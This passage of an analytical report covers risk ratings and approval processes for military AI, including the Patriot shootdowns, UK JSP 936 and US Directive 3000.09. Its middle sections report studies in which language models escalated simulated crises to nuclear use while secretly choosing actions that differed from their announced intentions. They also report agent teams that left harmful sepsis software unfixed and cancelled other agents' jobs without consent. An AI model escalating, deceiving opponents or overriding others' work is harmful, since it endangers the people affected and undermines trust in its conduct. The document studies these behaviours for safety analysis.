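- Patriots, radar aircraft and warships did not reliably share and match their information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot operation was largely automatic, which suits heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were nine missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition sorties.

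Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft there was American or British.

The Defense Science Board put the number of possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft "in the millions". If every flight came within view of all 60 units once, there were about 2.5 million encounters. Two shootdowns would then mean a rate of 0.8 per million encounters. That rate is Improbable under MIL-STD-882E's example ranges, so the standard's matrix rates the risk of a deadly mishap as Medium. Over the whole campaign, the same rate gives an 86% chance of at least one shootdown, which is Frequent, so the matrix rates the risk as High.

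Panwar's Risk Hierarchy would also place a purely defensive system of this kind at Medium, whether its crew or its computer decided to fire. That rating may be reasonable for one battery defending against missiles in otherwise empty airspace. But it would be the same with thousands of friendly aircraft overhead and no data link, because none of Panwar's parameters covers either condition.

### Escalation in simulated crises

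Researchers have studied reaction loops by having language models play the leaders of hostile states, as Rivera and colleagues did in 2024 with invented nations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases these ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

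In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that side knew.

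| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | Games reaching a strategic nuclear threat or worse | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages appear to be based on 14 appearances per model, counting its game against itself as two, so 7% is a single case. Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to the accident rule in his main text, but some of his footnotes describe them as the model's own choices. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen an "expanded nuclear campaign", which it called "strictly limited", and the accident turned this into total war.

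The opponents' responses are more informative about loops than the totals are. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but their most accommodating move was to return to the starting position.

Behaviour also depended on the setting and the opponent. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4 and finished by turn 7, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 reached it on turn 6 and played for 40 turns. An assessor who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines might have called it restrained. (Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the rest of the story.)

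Jensen and colleagues later tested eight models on single questions rather than unfolding crises. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each version of each scenario five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. All five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

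Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use when Jensen and colleagues asked it a single question, but it crossed the tactical threshold in 64% of Payne's games. Interaction is one likely reason, but the studies also gave the model different options, scenarios and roles, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to interaction.

A simulation can show that a pattern is possible and which conditions make it more common, and it may reveal a loop that belongs in an army's hazard log. It cannot provide the likelihood that a risk matrix requires. Neither study had human participants for comparison, nor did Drinkall's simulated air conflict, and Payne's models led whole states in a contest with winners and losers. An army that could simulate its own software accurately would still have to guess how the enemy's software behaves.

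### What teams of AI agents add

Two civilian studies from late 2026 tested whether an AI model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose how to balance them.

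In another task, they built a news recommender that had to balance avoiding misinformation against attracting views. The table shows how far the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up.

| Model | Sepsis software | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
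| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Testing a model alone, or in a team on a different task, was therefore a poor guide to how safe its team would be.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and when they saw that it would miss sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in whether anyone tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap across models. The explanation fits the news task less well. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told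 to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent who had authority to fix any part of the program.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of using agents to serve people who share a resource: one agent serving everyone, and a team in which each person had a separate agent. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the teams produced worse group outcomes in all four settings. When researchers' agents had to share a limited computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single coordinator.

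Larger teams of AI agents often did less. As Claude Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Some other models acted too much instead, cancelling or shrinking other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

In a simulated clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents that could not message each other had a higher success rate at booking patients (81%) than teams that could (69.5%), although the agents without messaging still shared a calendar and notes. Clear instructions about urgent bookings raised the messaging teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% achieved by a single coordinator.

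The percentages do not apply to military systems. The agents booked appointments and wrote programs without enemy interference, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. The same mechanisms could occur in planning software made of several language-model agents. If one agent identifies targets, another chooses munitions and a third plans routes, each may do its own task and leave the others to consider the effect on civilians. Allied units whose agents compete for the same surveillance drone could cancel each other's requests. Both studies are good evidence against applying agents' individual ratings to the team they form, but much weaker evidence about missiles and radars that do not run on language models.

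### How far each method reaches

Panwar's hierarchy deals with emergence mainly by ranking swarms as High. This is a sensible warning, but it doesn't distinguish a swarm that attacks on one drone's mistake from one that attacks only when three drones agree. In his scheme, networking never raises a weapon's level, and it lowers some fully autonomous sensors and shooters from High to Medium.

A risk matrix can include an emergent hazard only after someone names it, which is easier than listing every cause. Before the war, an assessor could have written "a Patriot destroys a friendly aircraft" and rated the severity Catastrophic without knowing about the missing codes. Likelihood would have been much harder to estimate, because it depended on the aircraft, the battery, the links and the amount of traffic. One useful change would be to give such outcomes their own entries, each covering a whole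 campaign. Each entry would be assigned to an official with authority over every system involved, because the owner of the Patriot programme could not have fixed the Tornado's cockpit warning.

For fault trees, the problem is again dependence between failures. Suppose the encrypted IFF check fails once in 1,000 encounters and the unencrypted check once in 100. If the failures are independent, both checks fail once in 100,000 encounters. But a battery with no data link may have no unencrypted codes, in which case the unencrypted check always fails and both fail once in 1,000. An analyst who didn't know that the link affected the codes would underestimate the rate by a factor of 100.

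STPA, which looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback, is better suited to finding such a dependence. McCarthy used its counterpart for investigating accidents. His control structure ran from the coalition's headquarters in Qatar down to the aircraft and the battery, so he could ask who coordinated the flight routes with the missile units. An analyst who drew the boundary around the battery would probably not have asked this. But McCarthy worked ten years later and had the board's findings, so his analysis cannot show that STPA would have predicted the accident. Reaction loops are even harder to find, because half of the control structure belongs to the enemy.

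The UK's JSP 936 states that the potential for "inter-system emergent effects and cascaded failures must be considered", but it provides no method for doing so. It also recommends understanding how an AI system behaves among the other systems it works with. The MOD requires its senior officials for responsible AI to have ways of capturing risks from other AI projects, which could at least reveal that two projects affect each other. But the directive does not say which combinations to examine, how to estimate their likelihood or when the analysis is sufficient, so a team could comply with only a brief discussion.

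### Perrow's argument and the reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however well people run them. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators cannot quickly understand, and tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little time to intervene. Extra safety devices may not solve the problem, because each one adds more possible interactions. Perrow wanted societies to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power for this reason.

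Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied with studies of organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. On US aircraft carriers, for instance, crews land jets on a small moving deck, often at night. The researchers attributed the low number of accidents to constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes, and a willingness to let the person with the best information decide, so that even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

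The Patriot shootdowns support parts of both views. An unusual combination of ordinary conditions misled the crew, and a minute was not enough time to work out what was happening, much as Perrow would expect. But the IFF problem had appeared in exercises for years, and a more reliable organisation would have fixed it or stopped depending on IFF. Perrow could answer that organisations under pressure often ignore such warnings.

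Whether an accident is "unavoidable" also depends on how often a system is exposed to the danger. At the rate estimated for Iraq, we would expect two shootdowns in 2.5 million encounters. If the coalition had kept 99% of flights away from the Patriots, the chance of any shootdown would have fallen from 86% to about 2%, even without better equipment. Perrow's argument gives good reason to doubt that any hazard log is complete, but it does not show that armies must give up a system to reduce how often accidents happen.

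The Berkeley reply may be weaker for military AI than for aircraft carriers. Carrier crews practise the same operations thousands of times and see the results at once. A crew has less chance to learn how its software behaves if the software changes every month, and few armies get regular practice against an enemy's real systems.

### Reducing hazards that nobody has listed

Joint exercises let armies run systems together before a war, but they are unlikely to reproduce a rare accident. At a rate of two shootdowns in 41,000 flights, an exercise of 1,000 flights under the same conditions would have had about a 5% chance of producing one. Organisers should therefore count warning signs, such as unanswered IFF queries or friendly aircraft that the computer labels as missiles. The IFF results also show that an exercise helps only if somebody has the money and authority to act on its findings.

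An army can also field systems in stages. It might connect three systems, which have only three pairs and one triple to assess, before adding a fourth. Or it could have the software classify aircraft for a while before letting it fire. The coalition flew nearly 1,400 sorties a day in Iraq, so even a few days of comparing the computer's labels with known flights could have revealed many errors. Staging is less useful against reaction loops, because an enemy may not respond until the weapon is live.

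Incident reports can reveal interactions that nobody thought to test. But if every component met its specification, each team may decide that the incident belongs in another team's log. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) describes a similar gap for AI that advises governments on going to war. It argues that people blame design faults or user error and overlook the integrators, who connect the software to the organisation. Making one integrator responsible for reports about the combined system would help, as long as that person could order changes. Reports also have to lead to action quickly; the second Patriot shootdown came only ten days after the first.

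Limits on speed and area work even when nobody has identified the exact hazard. If an army allows its software only one forceful response an hour, ten such responses take at least nine hours, and officials have time to call the other side. The MOD requires measures that bound an AI system's behaviour, and suggests limits on place, time or function. But a crew that waits to be certain about a real anti-radiation missile may die. For the Patriots, limiting what they could fire at would have been safer than adding a delay. The British board thought the computer's criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. An enemy who discovered a corridor could fly down it, so the corridors would have to change.

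Finally, an army can rate a system again after a change. The MOD requires a new ethical risk assessment when changes to a project's scope or outputs could alter its overall risk, but a change in a neighbouring system might not trigger one. The MOD also requires users to monitor whether the operating environment still matches the one for which they approved the AI. That rule should prompt a review when a Patriot battery arrives without its data link or starts operating under heavy friendly air traffic.

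If developers updated each of ten systems once a month, assessors would have to do 1,080 reviews a year to review every affected pair after each update, before looking at any triples. They could start with systems that exchange data, use the same radio frequencies or operate in the same airspace. That rule would have picked out the jammer and the munition, and the Tornado and the Patriot, but it would miss two systems whose only connection is the enemy's reaction to both.

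## Whether ratings change what is approved and fielded

Neither the UK nor the United States appears to have published a case in which a risk rating stopped, delayed or altered a particular military AI system. Ratings may still have had such effects, but both countries keep most of the relevant decisions secret, and engineers may change a design before any official has to refuse it. The public record mainly shows who makes the decisions and how far each ministry has implemented its own rules.

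### Who decides in the UK

Under JSP 936, the UK directive on military AI, projects with a higher ethical risk rating need approval from more senior officials. The Ministry of Defence requires a rating for every use of AI, but its rules on risk assessment do not specify who assigns it. Under those rules, the senior leaders who oversee a system must review its ethical risks with advice from qualified staff. The organisation that wants the system therefore probably assigns the first rating.

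Each part of the ministry also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, whom project leaders must tell about medium-risk and high-risk projects. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), an MOD report on these officers' first year, calls their role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". The officers make sure their organisations have procedures for raising concerns, but they do not test or certify systems, and the report mentions no power to veto a project.

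Projects rated Major or higher go to officials outside their own organisation, who can question the rating, while projects rated Minor or Moderate may never face outside review. For large projects and those with significant ethical risk, the MOD recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance. The directive's strictest rule requires halting a system when severe harm is already occurring, whatever rating the system received earlier.

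### The first year of JSP 936

Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, had nominated a responsible officer by October 2025. The MOD says the work is at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and several had updated their internal policies. A minority said they were not yet using AI. All the officers said in their statements that the greatest difficulty was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Without them, an organisation may struggle to judge the evidence behind a rating.

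The report does not say how many projects received each rating, how many went to ministers, or how many the approvers refused or sent back. It says local management of ethical risk varies but is appropriate to the risks each organisation holds, and gives no figures to check this against. The summary urges the ministry to act on the report's recommendations, which the published version does not list.

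The main effect the MOD claims is that the directive lets teams pursue AI projects with greater confidence, which speeds up adoption. That would change what the armed forces field, and would be good if the systems are safe. But the claim rests on statements from the organisations adopting the AI. They must have auditable evidence for these statements, but the report does not include it.

One year was also a short time to show results. In its cover note, the MOD calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools were still in development. An organisation that cannot yet meet a requirement is expected to understand the risk and plan how to comply. A project could therefore go ahead before its organisation met all of the directive's requirements.

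### The ethics panel

The ministry also has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, with members from universities, industry, civil society and defence. It had met ten times by October 2025. It reviews draft policies and case studies, but its role is to advise and challenge the ministry, not to approve systems.

According to minutes published by the MOD (2024), participants in a May 2024 meeting warned that ethical risk assessment should not become a "tick-box exercise", because the same principle can raise different risks in different operations. They described setting risk thresholds as an ongoing process, wanted a diverse range of people to take part in assessments, and thought that safety cases might need reassessment as conditions change. The minutes record no verdict on any named system.

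Much of the meeting concerned urgent purchases, in which the ministry buys equipment quickly for a current operation. Participants noted that rushed testing makes it harder to quantify how predictable a system is, and suggested that more explainable AI might have to make up for this. Explanations are only a partial substitute, because an operator may learn from one why a recogniser labelled a particular ambulance a truck, but not how often it will make that mistake. The panel also thought it "questionable" to give up robustness and reliability for speed. The minutes do not record whether the ministry changed its process for urgent purchases as a result.

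### What is hard to apply

*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, reviews the directive's requirements and identifies eight areas of difficulty. These include managing evidence, the interaction between people and AI, and ethical considerations, according to an AI-generated summary in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The abstract also mentions whether evidence and argument are adequate. Cockburn and Farrow see the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Their study interprets the directive's text, so it can show where teams are likely to get stuck but not how often they do.

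Ratings depend partly on how much evidence an assessor considers enough. Suppose a project team has tested a recogniser on 300 pictures and believes its operators will catch most errors. One assessor may accept this as proof that the controls work and rate the system Moderate, while another may ask for field trials and rate it Major in the meantime. Unless guidance settles how much evidence is enough, both can claim to have followed the directive.

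Outsiders cannot fully check how the ministry handles such cases. The second part of JSP 936 contains the ethical risk assessment toolkit, which is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards for defence teams. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a separate Defence AI Centre handbook that shows developers and suppliers what evidence the ministry expects.

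Contracts are another weak point. In *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Luke Pollard (2025) said that AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standards as AI that the ministry develops itself. The directive also requires users to monitor a system's performance "at an appropriate rate". But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that contracts do not yet set out this duty in concrete terms, and the responsible officers also reported a pressing need for more consistent terms. Without a contractual right to performance data, the ministry may be unable to tell that a system rated "Moderate" has become more dangerous.

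### Senior reviews in the United States

The American process starts with a classification instead of a rating. The DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a programme to establish whether its weapon is autonomous and whether an exemption applies. The directive includes a flow chart for deciding this and set up a working group that programmes can consult. Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the group's value would depend on who sat on it and how the Pentagon used it. If a programme concludes that its weapon is exempt, Pentagon guidance is supposed to require it to document that conclusion before formal development and again before fielding.

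A weapon that is not exempt needs two approvals:

| Stage | Officials who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |

These officials can refuse a weapon, so their review affects fielding more directly than a risk rating does. But a high risk rating does not trigger the review. A semi-autonomous missile is exempt even if it has a High hazard under MIL-STD-882E, while a non-exempt autonomous weapon needs the review even if all its hazards are Low. The DoD requires both kinds of weapon to follow the safety standard, so the ratings may inform the review, but they do not determine who conducts it.

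Little is known about how the officials have used this power. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. By 2023, the department had stopped giving such answers. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon expert said that reviews under the new version had begun but the details were classified, and spokespeople declined to discuss any particular weapon. The department does not appear to have published a count of reviews, refusals or waivers since then.

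The 2019 statement has at least three possible explanations. Programmes may have avoided designs that would need a review, in which case the directive was changing weapon designs even though no one refused a weapon. The exemptions may have covered everything the armed forces wanted. Or the technology may not have been ready. The statement alone does not show which explanation is right.

### Faster approval in 2025 and 2026

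Since then, the Pentagon has emphasized speed more. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to be cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Under the directive, this office evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have passed rigorous and realistic tests. With fewer staff, it could scrutinize each weapon less, although the services also run their own tests.

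Testing can improve without delaying a weapon. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended 13 changes to weapons buying and testing. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes the changes as intended to get weapons to troops faster while improving tests and evaluations.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum also reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later that a rushed revision could increase friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary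 might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, so that allies would withdraw access to their bases. He also asked what the new version would do about targeting recommendations from decision-support software, most of which the 2023 version does not cover.

The deadline fell in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest one publicly known. The revision may be finished but unreleased, or it may be late.

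Other changes affect who controls approvals and how long they take. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had created a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. In November he issued guidance to reform the lengthy approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Each change could leave reviewers with less time, though neither necessarily removes a safety check.

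According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO asked ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects in a survey from October 2026. The ten projects included software that identifies targets.

| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets | 4 |
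| They did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment | 3 |

Most of the surveyed projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, though some were still at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The survey is too small to reliably estimate what share of all 300 projects had taken such steps.

The office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October. Hegseth had said in January that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment". An official who wants to delay a system because of its rating would have to argue against that view.

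Even a diligent programme may miss some requirements because they are spread over several documents. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) checks the Pentagon's rules for buying software against a hypothetical targeting programme. It finds that the rules cover AI testing explicitly only when combined with supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. The core testing guidance lacks some of what a programme would need to plan strong tests.

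### Incentives to rate low

A programme that rates its own system usually gains from a lower rating, because approval then takes fewer signatures and less time. Public evidence documents the rules that create this incentive, but not how people respond to it.

| Incentive | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A lower rating makes approval easier | UK ratings of Minor and Moderate stay within the organisation | Teams underrate risks to save time |
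| A threshold invites ratings just below it | A Major rating sends a UK project to a defence-wide committee | Borderline projects end up as Moderate |
| An exemption avoids senior review | The US directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons | Programmes describe weapons as semi-autonomous to avoid the review |
| Secrecy protects a poor rating from criticism | The Pentagon will not discuss reviews of particular weapons, and the UK toolkit is not public | Raters are less careful because outsiders cannot compare their work |

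*JSP 936 V1.1 — Dependable AI in Defence*, from the supplier NOVA, advertises an ethical risk assessment of the company's own AI product, which it rates as Moderate, the highest rating that avoids the defence-wide committee. The rating may well be correct, and a supplier's own assessment does not bind the ministry. A single case also cannot show that ratings cluster below the threshold.

Even a cluster of ratings just below the threshold would not by itself suggest that teams underrate risk. A team can move from Major to Moderate by overrating a weak safeguard, but also by adding a real one, in which case the threshold has led it to improve the system. Suppose teams rate 50 of 60 projects as Moderate and 10 as Major, while independent assessors with the same evidence rate 30 as Moderate and 30 as Major. That gap would suggest that the teams underrated the risk of some projects.

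Some incentives work in the other direction. A project leader who fears blame for an accident may prefer a higher rating, because a minister's signature spreads the responsibility. Commanders also have reason to resist a weapon that might hit their own troops. Nobody outside the two ministries can say which pressure is usually stronger.

### The practitioners' defence

Practitioners such as Jack Shanahan, who published the revised risk hierarchy, reply that ratings add to the legal reviews and tests that armed forces already conduct, and that outsiders underestimate this scrutiny. The American directive partly supports this view. The DoD describes the senior approvals as supplementary to its other requirements, so weapons with a low rating or an exemption still go through testing and legal review.

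Refusals are hard to find partly because reviews can affect a weapon in other ways. A lawyer may restrict its use, or a test team may send it back for repairs, and neither decision would appear as the result of a rating. Developers who expect a strict review may also drop a dangerous feature before anyone records it. The lack of public refusals is therefore weak evidence that ratings do nothing.

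But the defence makes the ratings harder to justify, because if lawyers and testers would have made the same decisions anyway, the ratings added only paperwork. The defence also depends on the other checks being well staffed, which is less certain given the GAO's findings and the cuts to the testing office. And when practitioners ask outsiders to trust scrutiny they cannot see, the outsiders will have difficulty telling a sound process from a poor one.

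### Evidence that would settle the question

The most important missing evidence is a set of published ratings matched with how the same systems later performed. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether systems rated Moderate cause less harm than those rated Major, or whether officials were right to approve them. The Pentagon may lack some of this evidence too. The GAO found that the department was not prepared to share lessons from its AI purchases because its policies did not require anyone to collect them.

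Armed forces have good reason not to publish each weapon's faults, since an enemy could exploit them. Yearly totals would reveal much less. A ministry could publish how many systems received each rating, how many ratings changed on review, and how often approvers refused a system or attached conditions. The Pentagon could publish similar totals for senior reviews and waivers.

Totals still would not show what would have happened without the rating. To find out, the UK could send a random sample of Moderate projects to the defence-wide committee anyway. If the committee demanded important changes to 2 of 40 projects, the threshold would be letting few problems through, but if it demanded them for 20, the rating would be keeping projects from a review that would have changed them.
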